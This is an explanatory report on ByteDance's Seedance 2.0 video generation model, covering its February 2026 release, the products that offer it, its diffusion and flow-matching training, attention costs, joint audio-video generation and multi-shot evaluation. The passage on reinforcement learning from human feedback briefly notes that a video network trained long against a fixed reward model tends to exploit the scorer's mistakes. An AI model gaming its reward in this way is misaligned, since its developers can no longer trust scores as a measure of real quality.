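# ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video generation model and its release in February 2026

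## What Seedance 2.0 is and how it was released

Seedance 2.0 is an artificial intelligence model from ByteDance, the Chinese internet company behind TikTok, that generates short videos with sound. ByteDance opened it to a limited group of users in China on 7 February 2026 and announced it officially on 12 February. The user describes a scene in writing and can add pictures, video clips and sound recordings to guide the result. The model then generates a clip of 4 to 15 seconds, which can contain several shots (the stretches of video between cuts). It produces the speech, sound effects and music together with the picture.

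Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips per request, according to ByteDance Seed's announcement, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026). The limit is twelve files in total, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0*. ByteDance Seed's April technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), gives the native output resolutions as 480p and 720p, meaning 480 or 720 rows of pixels. PetaPixel's *A New AI Video Model From ByteDance is Making Waves* gives a higher figure, 2K, which circulated in the first days, but the developers' own figures are safer to rely on.

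One of the prompts that ByteDance published on 12 February uses only text. It describes a pair of figure skaters in competition, with the camera starting low on the ice behind the blades. During a spin, the man tilts slightly off his axis and the rhythm breaks. The woman, in a deep-blue dress, steadies herself and gives him a look that means "Stay with me". They recover, go into a lift and finish with a synchronized jump. Although the prompt is a long paragraph, the model still has to fill in most of what a viewer will see and hear, such as the faces, the stands and the scrape of the blades.

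Seedance 2.0 can generate a video from text alone (text-to-video), from text and a starting image (image-to-video), or from text and images, videos or sounds that the result must follow (reference-to-video). In ByteDance's example of reference-to-video generation, the user supplies four images: a shooting script with a storyboard, a character, a location and the props. In the text, the user assigns each image its role and asks for a 15-second film. The model can also change parts of an existing clip or continue it past its last frame.

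### How noise becomes a video

A video generation model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose adjustable numbers engineers have tuned using many videos with written descriptions. It computes new frames from the patterns captured in those numbers rather than searching a library for existing footage. According to ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.0* (2025), the developers of the first version cut their source videos into pieces of at most 12 seconds, cropped away logos and subtitles where they could, and used a second AI model to write a detailed caption for each piece. The captions describe actions and camera movements as well as the look of people and places.

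*Seedance 1.0* uses diffusion, and ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) shows that its successor does too. In training, the engineers mix random noise, like the static on an untuned television, into a real clip, sometimes adding a little and sometimes so much that nothing recognisable remains. The network receives the noisy clip with its caption and estimates what to remove. A program compares the estimate with the right answer, which the engineers know because they added the noise, and adjusts the network's parameters to make the next estimate slightly better. After enough rounds, the network can take a clip with almost any amount of noise and estimate how to change it towards one that fits the caption.

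To generate a clip, the program uses the same ability but starts from pure static and the user's prompt, with no real clip beneath the noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network for another pass. Early passes settle the coarse layout (two figures, pale ice below, dark stands behind), and later ones fill in the folds of the dress and the spray from the blades. Because the static is random, the same prompt gives a different clip each time, and some are better than others. One early user, whose post PetaPixel reproduced, used the Chinese expression "drawing cards" for the old routine of trying one video model after another until something usable came up. Because results vary, The Decoder warned that ByteDance's demonstration clips were almost certainly the best of a larger batch.

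Every pass takes computing time, so developers try to use few of them. For *Seedance 1.0*, ByteDance used distillation, which trains the network to reach a comparable result in fewer, larger steps. Distillation and other engineering work made generation about ten times faster, and a five-second 1080p clip took 41.4 seconds to generate on Nvidia's L20 chip.

Compression saves more computation. A separate network first packs the video into a grid of cells. In *Seedance 1.0*, each cell represents a block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames and stores 48 numbers instead of the raw block's 3,072. Diffusion runs entirely on these cells, and a decoder then turns them back into pixels. The decoder's quality limits how sharp the video can be.

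Cleaning up each cell separately would make the video inconsistent, because a cell on the skater's shoulder has to match the rest of the dress, in this frame and in frames several seconds away. To avoid this, the network uses attention. For each cell, it calculates how relevant every other cell is and mixes in information from the others in proportion. The shoulder cell draws on cells that show the dress earlier in the clip and on the word "deep-blue" in the prompt, so the dress stays the same colour. A network built from attention layers is a transformer, and one that removes noise this way is a diffusion transformer.

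Doubling the number of cells quadruples the number of comparisons attention must make. *Seedance 1.0* therefore uses two kinds of layer. One relates the cells within a single frame to one another and to the words of the prompt. The other relates cells in the same region of the picture across all the frames, without using the prompt.

This procedure contains no rule for gravity or for how a blade grips ice. If the skaters land convincingly, it is because the network has learned how such landings look on video. ByteDance's announcement describes the model as "strictly following real-world physical laws" in the skating scene, which is too strong judging even by the company's own April report. In that report, the developers list minor deformations, implausible motion in unusual cases and lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers among the problems still to fix.

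### ByteDance, its products and the earlier versions

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in Beijing in 2012, and by 2025 it had about 120,000 employees. Its AI research team, Seed, dates from 2023 and has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States. Seed says more than 50 applications run on its models.

ByteDance offers Seedance 2.0 to the public through several of its products. The first was Jimeng, its Chinese site for AI images and video, which is called Dreamina abroad. The model is also available in Doubao, the company's chatbot app in China, which had 330 million users by May 2026, and in CapCut, a video editing app called Jianying in China. Companies that want to build the model into their own software buy access from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, or from its foreign counterpart, BytePlus.

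CapCut may matter most for reach. It has a reported 736 million monthly mobile users, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article argues that ByteDance has an advantage because it owns both a video generator and an editing app, while competitors have one or the other.

The model has several names because it is offered in so many products. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0*, the notice for users outside China, puts the foreign brand, Dreamina, before the model's name, as do the public leaderboards that rank video models. Volcano Engine's customers use the model ID "doubao-seedance-2-0-260128". If the last six digits are a date, as they appear to be, ByteDance had finalized this version by 28 January, ten days before anyone outside the company could try it.

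Seedance 2.0 followed two earlier versions. Seedance 1.0, from June 2025, made silent clips from text or a starting image and could keep the same characters across several shots. Seedance 1.5 pro, which ByteDance launched on 16 December 2025, added sound, generated together with the video, including lip-synced speech in several languages and Chinese dialects.

ByteDance Seed's *Sound and Vision, All in One Take* (2025), the launch post for the December version, lists physical stability in complex motion, conversations between several characters, and singing as the model's remaining weaknesses. The skating prompt tests the first of these. ByteDance released version 2.0 to users less than eight weeks after that post. Its main additions were the wider choice of inputs, the editing functions and stereo sound.

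### The release, day by day

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 as the Spring Festival, China's main holiday, was approaching. According to *China 5*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Chinese technology companies treat the holiday as the best time of year to win new users for their AI products. Kuaishou, ByteDance's rival in short video, had released its own new model, Kling 3.0, only days earlier.

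The test version went live on Jimeng on Saturday 7 February. Accounts differ on who could use it. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* describes "open testing", while The Decoder and PetaPixel say access was restricted to a group of Jimeng users. Osawa's *ByteDance debuts Seedance 2.0*, in The Information, also includes selected Jianying users. These accounts are compatible if ByteDance ran the test publicly but limited access, which seems likely because Sixth Tone reported that even the official launch was gradual and users needed points to generate anything.

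Clips appeared the same day. The user who wrote of drawing cards posted on 7 February about a 15-second martial arts fight made with a character owned by the user's company. The user said a business partner had spent a day trying and failing to get the effect, which now took five minutes. More examples followed on Sunday and Monday. By 9 February, an AFP report on SpaceDaily had described the typical output as long, blockbuster-style fantasy fights and swooping zooms onto detailed surfaces, and some viewers were comparing Seedance 2.0 with Sora 2, the video model OpenAI had released the year before.

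Also on Monday 9 February, Pan Tianhong, a well-known Chinese technology reviewer, published a test in which the model imitated his voice and his office from very little material. Soon afterwards, and before the official launch, ByteDance restricted the use of real people as references.

ByteDance officially launched Seedance 2.0 on Thursday 12 February with a post on the Seed team's website. In it, the team set out the input limits and example prompts, summarised its own evaluation, and acknowledged that the model was "still far from perfect", with occasional audio distortion, unreliable lettering and trouble keeping several characters consistent. The technical report, published two months later, gives more detailed scores and includes leaderboard figures from 8 April.

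### Why the dates differ

Sources give different release dates for Seedance 2.0 because they refer to different events. The Center for China Analysis gives 7 February, when the first users got access. Reuters' *ByteDance's AI Video Generator Creates Another DeepSeek Moment* (2026) reports that ByteDance "officially" unveiled the model on 12 February, and Sixth Tone also gives that date for the official launch.

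The third date, Monday 9 February, has less support. It appears in an AI-generated timeline beside Caixin's *ByteDance Unveils New AI Video Model, Sparking Rally in Chinese Tech Stocks* (2026), an article from 10 February. Clips from the preceding Saturday show that the release had already begun. Pan's review came out on Monday, and the stock market, closed over the weekend, first reacted that day, so the timeline probably gives the day the model drew attention rather than the day it launched.

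ByteDance's post of 12 February says the company "recently launched" the model, which places the launch before the announcement. The technical report gives only "early February 2026" for the official release in China. Where a single date is necessary, 7 February is the better choice for first availability and 12 February for the official announcement. Neither date applies outside China, where ByteDance was still bringing the model to new markets through CapCut on 25 March.

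People who say that Seedance 2.0 appeared without a launch event are also referring to the five-day gap between the product's release and the official announcement. Most of the publicity during that gap came from users' clips. Trivium China's *ByteDance's seedance 2.0 sets a new bar in AI video* (2026), a policy briefing from 10 February, reports that the company "quietly rolled out" the model over the weekend.

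Although the test was quiet, ByteDance already had demonstration videos ready, and The Decoder printed the prompts for some of them. One shows a girl hanging up laundry, and another shows a figure in a painting who reaches out of the frame to steal a sip of cola. Both also appear in the post of 12 February, so the company had evidently prepared its material in advance and held back the formal announcement.

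ByteDance announced the next version before releasing it, the reverse of what it did with Seedance 2.0. Volcano Engine announced Seedance 2.5 on 23 June, while internal testing was still finishing, and promised it for early July, according to Caixin's *字节跳动将发布Seedance 2.5 增强生成时长和分辨率* (2026). ByteDance released it on 31 July, with clips of up to 30 seconds, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Seedance 3.0 may follow in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

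## How the model generates picture and sound together

ByteDance has explained its two earlier Seedance models much more fully than version 2.0. *Seedance 1.0* covers compression, training and acceleration in detail, but the model it describes made silent clips. *Seedance 1.5 pro* outlines how the developers added sound. Any explanation of version 2.0 has to start from these two papers and is partly inference.

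### From the prompt to latent tokens

In Seedance 1.0, a prompt passes through two language models before it reaches the layers that generate video. Those layers learned from long, detailed captions rather than short requests such as "two skaters, one stumbles," so ByteDance trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model from Alibaba, to rewrite requests as full captions. Some rewrites changed the user's meaning, so the developers trained the model further on pairs of correct and incorrect rewrites to make the correct ones more likely. The second model converts the caption into text tokens, lists of numbers that the video layers can process.

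The picture's tokens are its compressed cells, a form that engineers call "latent". The network that produces them, a variational autoencoder, has an encoder that packs video into latent tokens and a decoder that unpacks them. If $C$ is the count of numbers per token and $r_t$, $r_h$ and $r_w$ are the reduction factors in time, height and width, the compressed clip has this size relative to the raw one:

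$$r = \frac{C}{3\, r_t\, r_h\, r_w} = \frac{48}{3 \times 4 \times 16 \times 16} = \frac{1}{64}$$

The 3 stands for the red, green and blue values of each pixel. ByteDance trained the encoder and decoder with several penalties. One measures the difference between original and rebuilt pixel values, and another measures how different the two videos would look to a viewer. A further network learns to distinguish rebuilt video from real video, which pushes the decoder towards sharp texture. The encoder never uses later frames to compute a latent frame, so the same network can handle a still image as a one-frame clip.

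Sound needs its own compression. A digital recording is a list of air-pressure values, commonly 48,000 per second for each channel, so 15 seconds of stereo contain 1.44 million values. Audio generators typically compress these into tens of tokens per second. ByteDance has not published the rate for Seedance 1.5 pro or 2.0. At 50 tokens per second, a 15-second soundtrack would take 750 tokens, far fewer than the picture needs.

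When the user supplies only text, the program skips the encoders and starts from pure noise. At the end, the decoders turn the denoised tokens into video frames and an audio waveform.

### The flow-matching objective

Seedance 1.0 learned to remove noise through flow matching, a form of diffusion training in which the network estimates a direction of change. The developers name the method without printing its formula. In the standard version, a training program first mixes a real clip with noise:

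$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the real clip in latent form, and $\varepsilon$ is noise of the same shape, with every number drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise level $t$ runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise), and $x_t$ is the mixture at that level. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\varepsilon,\,t}\left[\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\varepsilon - x_0) \big\rVert^2\,\right]$$

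where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $c$ for the caption and any other guidance, and $v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ for the network's output. The double bars with the exponent give the sum of squared differences, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over clips, captions, noise and noise levels, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the resulting error. The target $\varepsilon - x_0$ is the velocity, meaning the rate at which the mixture changes as $t$ rises.

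Suppose a single latent number is 2 in the real clip and the noise drawn for it is −1. At $t = 0.5$, the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. To generate a clip, the program moves in the opposite direction, subtracting the velocity times the step length. One step of length 0.5 gives 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2, the original value.

If the network always output the exact velocity, one step from pure noise would be enough. But many different clips could have produced the same noisy mixture, and outputting their average gives the smallest squared error. Near pure noise, that average is a blur of every clip that fits the caption. The program therefore takes a short step, which rules out some of those clips, and runs the network again.

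The developers' program samples middle noise levels most often and shifts towards heavier noise for large or long clips. Neighbouring parts of a large video look much alike, so a network can average over them and recover the content from noise that would completely hide a small picture.

For picture and sound together, the natural extension is to train on both errors at once:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big\lVert v^{V}_\theta(x^{V}_t, x^{A}_t, t, c) - (\varepsilon^{V} - x^{V}_0)\big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big\lVert v^{A}_\theta(x^{V}_t, x^{A}_t, t, c) - (\varepsilon^{A} - x^{A}_0)\big\rVert^2\,\right]$$

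The letters $V$ and $A$ stand for video and audio, and $\lambda$ sets how much the audio error counts. ByteDance has not published its own version, so the weighting and the single noise level for both are assumptions. Each velocity depends on both noisy mixtures, so the network estimates the picture partly from the sound and vice versa.

### Two branches in Seedance 1.5 pro

Seedance 1.5 pro has a "dual-branch" diffusion transformer and a module that connects the branches. Its design builds on MMDiT, a type of transformer that Seedance 1.0 already used for text and video. In an MMDiT layer, each kind of token has its own set of weights, because words and image cells are very different data, but all of them enter one attention calculation. Attention mixes information from token $j$ into token $i$ with this weight:

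$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{m})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{m})}$$

The layer computes the query $q_i$ from token $i$ and the key $k_j$ from token $j$. Each is a list of $m$ numbers, and their product is large when token $j$ is relevant to token $i$. The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens $l$ and makes the weights add up to 1.

In a two-branch model, one branch processes picture tokens and the other processes sound tokens. The joint module passes information between them, so a token for the scrape of a skate blade can use information from the picture tokens where the blade meets the ice. ByteDance has not disclosed how the module does this. It could process all tokens in one shared attention calculation, as MMDiT does with text and picture tokens, or it could add separate layers in which sound tokens attend to picture tokens and vice versa. ByteDance also has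 not published the size of each branch or the number of connections between them.

Separate branches let the picture side learn from silent footage. ByteDance trained 1.5 pro on tasks that included video without sound, so the developers could use good clips even when the soundtrack was useless.

### Training in stages

The developers selected training clips with sound for how well the audio matched the picture, as well as for expressive motion. Online video often has music unrelated to the events on screen, and a network trained on enough of it would learn to ignore the picture. A captioning system described both the video and the audio. The developers also arranged the material in a planned order, or curriculum, but do not say what it was.

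The earlier report gives more detail about picture data. For Seedance 1.0, software removed clips that were blurred, shaky, static, pornographic or explicitly violent, and kept only the best clip from each group of near-duplicates. The developers then reduced over-represented subjects and sought more footage of rare ones. They say only that the videos came from "diverse public and licensed repositories" and don't list them.

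Training of Seedance 1.0 began with still images at 256 pixels. The developers then added clips of 3 to 12 seconds at 12 frames per second, raised the resolution to 640 pixels, and finished with video at 24 frames per second. Small images take little computation to process, so the network could learn what objects look like before training moved on to motion and detail, which take more.

After this broad training, the network went through supervised fine-tuning on a small, carefully chosen dataset. For Seedance 1.0, people checked the captions by hand, and the developers sorted the material into several hundred categories of style and motion. They trained separate models on different subsets and merged them into one. The developers also fine-tuned Seedance 1.5 pro, using high-quality clips with sound.

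The next stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare generated clips, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the video network then changes in the direction that raises the predicted score. Seedance 1.0 used three reward models. One, built on a model that handles both images and text, scored whether the clip matched the prompt and whether bodies and objects held their shape. Another scored motion, and the last judged beauty from individual key frames. During training, the program computed an estimate of the finished clip, $\hat{x}_0$, and adjusted the network to increase the combined reward

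$$\sum_k w_k\, R_k(\hat{x}_0, c)$$

where $R_k$ is the score from reward model $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. ByteDance compared this direct approach with three common alternatives and found it the most effective. The developers also alternated between improving the video model and updating the reward models. This makes sense, because a network trained for long against a fixed scorer tends to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

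For 1.5 pro, the developers extended the rewards to cover sound. They report gains in motion quality, visual aesthetics and audio fidelity. Work on the training system made this stage almost three times faster. They do not mention a separate reward for synchronization, although their human evaluators rated it.

The last step was distillation. In Seedance 1.0, one technique divided the path from noise to clip into segments and trained a faster copy of the network to jump from any point in a segment to its end. This alone gave a fourfold speed-up at competitive quality. Further training brought the faster copy's estimates into line with the original's and used a network informed by human preferences to penalise visible faults.

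Distillation, quantization and parallelism together make Seedance 1.5 pro generate clips more than ten times faster than before. Quantization stores numbers with fewer digits, and parallelism splits one job among several chips. Parallelism shortens the wait without reducing the total amount of calculation, so the cost may not fall as much as the generation time.

### What ByteDance has disclosed about version 2.0

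ByteDance has described the design of Seedance 2.0 only in general terms. In the launch post, ByteDance Seed mentions a "unified multimodal audio-video joint generation architecture", the efficiency of a "sparse architecture" and joint training on several kinds of media. The April technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, adds the terms "large-scale" and "highly efficient", but it has no chapter on methods, and almost all of its remaining pages cover evaluation. In *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, DeepLearning.AI lists the architecture, parameter count, and training data and methods as undisclosed.

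Some press accounts, such as Analytics Insight's article *Seedance 2.0*, attribute a "dual-branch diffusion transformer" to the new model. The launch post and the April report do not use that phrase and describe the architecture only in general terms. The phrase appears in the abstract of the 1.5 pro report, published in December, and writers probably took it from there.

The claim could still be true. ByteDance contrasts the "synchronized" generation of 1.5 with the "unified" generation of 2.0, which might suggest that the company merged the branches into a single network. But the developers had already used "unified" to describe the two-branch design of 1.5 pro, so the word is not enough to show that they merged them. It may instead refer to the wider range of inputs, since 2.0 also accepts video and audio. What ByteDance has published is consistent with two branches, one merged network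 or some mixture of the two.

"Sparse" is ambiguous as well. It can mean that attention skips most pairs of tokens, or that the model uses a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for any one token. Both save computation, but in different parts of the network, and the length of a video determines which part requires more computation.

### Why a 15-second clip is expensive

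A 15-second clip at 24 frames per second has 360 frames. With the compression ratios of Seedance 1.0, these become 90 latent frames. A picture of 1280 by 720 pixels becomes a grid of 80 by 45 cells, or 3,600. The whole clip therefore has

$$N = 90 \times 80 \times 45 = 324{,}000$$

tokens. (The encoder of 1.0 treats the first frame separately, which can add one latent frame, about 1% more.)

ByteDance has not confirmed that version 2.0 uses the same ratios as Seedance 1.0, but its billing suggests that it does. Volcano Engine counts about 308,880 tokens for a 15-second video, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 video model costs about $0.14 per second* (2026). *Seedance 2.0 Pricing*, a page from the reseller Segmind, calculates tokens as width × height × frame rate × duration, divided by 1,024. That divisor equals 4 × 16 × 16, the number of pixel positions in one cell of Seedance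 1.0. The formula gives 324,000 tokens for a 1280 by 720 picture and exactly 308,880 for one of 1248 by 704, which would be a slightly smaller 720p frame. This is good evidence that ByteDance bills by this unit, but weaker evidence that the network still uses the same compression, because ByteDance could have changed the compression and kept the old billing unit.

Full attention compares every token with every other, so it needs $N^2$ comparisons, or about 105 billion, in each layer and each denoising pass. If each token is represented by $d$ numbers, attention takes roughly $4N^2d$ arithmetic operations per layer, while the rest of a typical transformer layer takes about $24Nd^2$. Attention therefore takes $N/6d$ times as many operations as the rest of the layer, or about 13 times as many assuming $d$ is 4,096.

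At that width, attention in a single layer needs about 1.7 quadrillion operations, which would take 17 seconds on a chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second. If the network has 40 such layers and makes 50 passes, which are also assumed figures, the chip would need more than nine hours to produce one clip.

Restricting which tokens attention compares, as the alternating layers of Seedance 1.0 do, reduces this sharply. ByteDance has not published the size of the regions that the cross-frame layers connect, so the table uses an assumed division of the picture into 25 equal regions. The last row shows a different method, which skips blocks of comparisons whose weights would be close to zero.

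| Attention pattern for 324,000 tokens | Comparisons per layer | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Every token with every other | 105 billion | none |
| Only within each latent frame | 1.2 billion | 90 times |
| Across all frames, in 25 regions | 4.2 billion | 25 times |
| One tenth of all blocks | 10.5 billion | 10 times |

The alternating design saves computation, but a cell at the left edge of the first frame cannot use information directly from a cell at the right edge of the last one. The information has to move across the picture in one layer and between frames in another. Skipping blocks preserves direct links, but the program must correctly predict which blocks it can skip. ByteDance used block skipping to speed up Seedance 1.0 and needed what it calls "numerous efforts" to limit the effect on fine detail.

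A mixture of experts would reduce the $24Nd^2$ part but not the number of comparisons. Sparse attention would therefore save more computation for clips this long, so ByteDance's phrase more likely refers to that, though the company may well use both. Longer clips increase the need for it, because full attention over a 30-second clip from Seedance 2.5 would require four times as many comparisons at the same resolution. Kobsik (2026) reported in *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio* that this model still generates picture and sound in one pass.

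### Length, resolution and sound format

Users of Seedance 2.0 can generate clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p, in six aspect ratios from a wide 21:9 to an upright 9:16 for phones. In an upright clip, the 480 or 720 pixels are the width. ByteDance also offers a faster version, Seedance 2.0 Fast, for uses where waiting time matters, but doesn't explain how it differs internally.

The sound has two channels, so a voice can come from the left or the right. In the April report, the developers sometimes call it "binaural", which strictly means sound made to imitate what each ear would hear, usually for headphones. Elsewhere they call it "dual-channel", so they probably mean ordinary stereo. Music, effects and speech can play at the same time.

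The early reports of 2K output do not fit these figures, but a clip can be enlarged after the model generates it. *Seedance 2.0 Text-to-Video Upscaled*, a page from another reseller, Atlas Cloud, describes an option that enlarges the native 720p video to 1080p or 2K with a separate program, FlashVSR. Such programs add plausible fine detail to existing frames. ByteDance's own Seedance 1.0 worked in a similar way. It first generated 480p video, and a second diffusion network, the refiner, turned it into 720p or 1080p.

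ByteDance announced 4K for Seedance 2.0 in June, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 breaks the 30-second barrier for AI video generation*. The company has not explained how the 4K version works, but the model is unlikely to run the full generation process at that resolution. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so full attention would need 81 times as many comparisons, yet Segmind charges less per token for 4K than for 720p. The maximum native resolution of the February 2026 model is therefore 720p, and the 2K figure most likely refers to upscaled video.

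### Lip movement, impacts and remaining errors

One of ByteDance's launch prompts describes two swordsmen who charge at each other after a clap of thunder. The video switches to extreme slow motion when their weapons clash. A system that made the picture first and the sound afterwards would have to find the frame where the blades meet and place a noise there. If rain or motion blur hid the blades, it would have to guess. It also could not change when the blades meet to suit the rhythm of the soundtrack.

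Speech is harder to add after the video is made. The lips must close for a "p", "b" or "m", and if the video was generated without the words, the lips will close at the wrong times. Generating the speech first solves that problem, but it also determines the timing of everything else, including when the speaker turns away or puts down a glass.

In joint generation, the picture and sound can both change until the last pass. Early on, the noisy picture may only roughly suggest that the swords meet about halfway through, and the noisy sound may only roughly suggest a loud event. Each influences the estimate for the other, so the two can settle on the same moment. The network has learned from real recordings, where impacts and their sounds almost always coincide, so a mismatch is improbable, and the next passes tend to correct it.

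Picture and sound have to be synchronized more finely than one latent frame, which covers four video frames, or a sixth of a second. Lips can close and open again in that time, so the 48 numbers in each cell of the latent grid must also encode movement within the interval, and the decoder has to reproduce it accurately.

In scenes with several speakers, the network also has to match each voice to one mouth and keep the other mouths still, although any of them could plausibly be talking. When ByteDance evaluated 1.5 pro, typical errors included mouths that moved without speech and speech without a moving mouth. Version 2.0 handles conversations much better in the company's own ratings, but such errors still occur. For clips generated from text alone, it scored no higher than 1.5 pro on synchronizing off-screen voices. This may be because a network that has learned to pair voices with mouths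 tends to match an off-screen voice to a mouth in the picture.

Joint generation does not improve the quality of the sound itself. ByteDance acknowledged distortion at the launch and still listed it as a fault in April, together with noise, but has not named a cause. One possible cause is the audio decoder, which limits the clarity of the sound just as the video decoder limits sharpness. Another is that an accelerated model uses few denoising passes, so it has less opportunity to separate a voice from the music and rain around it.

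## How one prompt becomes a sequence of shots

Within a single shot, each frame looks much like the one before it, so a video model can get most of a frame right by slightly changing the previous one. At a cut, nearly every pixel changes. The actor's face, the clothes, the room and the direction of the light still have to match, even though the camera shows them from a new distance and angle. The model therefore has to distinguish the features of the scene from the effects of camera position.

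*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a test of multi-shot generation, reports that developers of conventional models split source videos at every cut and train on the pieces, so the models get little practice at making cuts. Such models tend to cut only when the story moves to a new place. The researchers rewrote 24 scripts so that the second shot moved to a new location, and ran both versions on three models with weak shot control. The change added a shot boundary in 32 of the 72 pairs and removed a boundary in 3. Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 showed no significant difference between cutting within a location and cutting to a new one.

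### The design of Seedance 1.0

ByteDance trained Seedance 1.0 on clips that could contain several shots if the shots followed on from one another. Each shot had its own detailed caption.

*Seedance 1.0* includes a three-shot example. A woman with short hair and a red dress sits crying outside a bar. A close-up shows cigarette butts and empty bottles at her feet. Then a man in a suit walks up and pats her on the shoulder. A single caption for the whole clip wouldn't mark which words apply to which shot, so the man might already be standing there in the opening shot.

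The developers therefore interleave text and picture tokens in one sequence, for example the first caption, the first shot, the second caption, the second shot. Attention takes no account of order by itself, so the network also needs each token's position. Seedance 1.0 uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position $p$:

$$(R_{p_i} q_i)\cdot(R_{p_j} k_j) = q_i \cdot R_{p_j-p_i}\,k_j$$

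$R_p$ is the rotation for position $p$. Only the difference between the two positions appears on the right-hand side, so the attention weight depends on how far apart the tokens are as well as on their content. Picture tokens have three coordinates (time, height and width), while text tokens have one. Each caption sits next to its own shot in the sequence, so the network can learn to give that caption more weight than the others when processing the shot.

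Captions alone can't keep the woman looking the same from shot to shot, since "short hair and a red dress" fits countless women. The alternating attention layers have to keep her face consistent across the cut, even if it moves from the upper left of a wide shot to the centre of a close-up. The model denoises all the shots together, so her face can become consistent across them while it is still vague.

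*Seedance 1.0* lists several kinds of cut that the model can make, including shot–reverse shot, which alternates between two people in conversation, and the match cut, which joins two shots through a similar shape or movement. As evidence, the paper shows a few sample frames beside frames from Kling 2.1 and Google's Veo 3. It gives no separate score for multi-shot work.

ByteDance has not confirmed that version 2.0 keeps any of this design. *Seedance 1.5 pro* mentions "autonomous camera scheduling" and better narrative coherence, and *Seedance 2.0* says the new model has a "native, professional multi-shot narrative capability", but neither explains how the model produces several shots. Version 2.0 can cut within one location, which suggests that ByteDance still trains on clips with several shots. Whether it still interleaves captions in the same way is unknown.

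### Short prompts, shot lists and storyboards

A user can leave the shots to the model, list them with times, or supply a storyboard as an image.

With a short prompt, the system has to choose the number of shots, their order and the camera positions. In version 1.0, the language model that rewrites prompts probably made many of these choices, since the video network had learned from one caption per shot. ByteDance Seed says that version 2.0 can "automatically plan camera language", but its example is a weak demonstration because the user has already specified most of the camera work. The prompt describes a family's New Year video in which the camera pans quickly along a row of portraits, and each relative comes to life as the camera passes.

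A shot list gives the user more control. The scripts in *MSBench* specify when each shot starts and ends, the camera's angle, distance and movement, what happens, and how the shot joins the next one. Seedance 2.0 receives all this as ordinary text, so it processes a time such as "3.5 seconds" like any other phrase. Some research systems take shot lengths as a separate input. One of them, MultiShotMaster, scored 87.0 out of 100 on cut timing, higher than any commercial model tested.

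A user can supply a storyboard image to show the framing as well as describe it. In ByteDance's healing-film example, the model has to take the shot sizes, camera movements and wording from a single picture of the shooting script. This suits directors who already work from drawings, but the model must read the panels in the right order and treat the notes as instructions rather than as part of the scene.

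### The sword fight, shot by shot

ByteDance's sword-fight prompt falls between a loose idea and a shot list. It describes the action in order and includes several camera instructions, but it has no shot numbers or times. The table shows one reasonable way to divide it into shots.

| Shot | What the prompt asks for | What has to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Face-off | A slow push in between a swordsman in white and a blademaster in a straw cape, with the focus moving between raindrops and sword hilts | Costumes, weapons, bamboo and rain, which this shot establishes |
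| Charge | Thunder, then a fast pan in profile as their feet splash through mud | Each fighter comes from the side where he stood |
| Clash | Extreme slow motion, a ring of rainwater thrown outwards, sliced bamboo leaves | The same weapons, and mud on the same clothes |
| Landing | Normal speed again, with the fighters back to back | Their new positions follow from the way they passed each other |
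| Hat | The blademaster's bamboo hat splits open and the scene ends abruptly | The hat has been on his head, whole, since the start |

The prompt mentions the hat only near the end, so if the rewriting model based the first caption on the opening sentences alone, the blademaster would start bareheaded. To prevent this, either the rewriting model has to add the hat to the earlier captions, or the network has to carry it back from the last shot. The network can do this because it generates all the shots together. A system that finished them one by one could not go back and add the hat.

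The mud is harder to keep track of because the prompt mentions it only as something their footsteps throw up. The model has to infer that stains from the charge should still be on the white robe after the cut, as they would be if a careful film crew had shot the scene.

### How raters judge a sequence

ByteDance added narrative quality to its test set, SeedVideoBench 2.0, and brought in experts from advertising and game production for the subjective ratings. Under "cinematographic language", they check whether the order and choice of shots support the story. They look for redundant shots, mismatched shot sizes, uneven pacing and breaches of the 180-degree rule.

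That rule concerns an imaginary line through two characters. If the camera stays on one side, the swordsman remains on the left of the screen and the blademaster on the right. If it crosses the line during the charge, they swap places and each seems to have turned around. But in the landing shot, a swap would be correct if viewers had seen the fighters run past each other, so a rater has to follow the action and not just compare positions before and after a cut.

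Plot design is a separate criterion. Raters judge whether the model can turn a vague or brief prompt into something coherent and engaging, and whether the lighting, framing, costumes and sets form a consistent style.

ByteDance has not published a separate score for narrative quality. The closest figures are its ratings for prompts that test editing rhythm, combined shot instructions and scripts, on a scale from 1 to 5:

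| Type of prompt | Motion: Seedance 2.0 | Motion: Kling 3.0 | Prompt following: Seedance 2.0 | Prompt following: Kling 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing rhythm, from text | 4.21 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| Combined shots, from text | 3.86 | 3.00 | 3.29 | 2.57 |
| Long script, from text | 3.57 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 2.86 |
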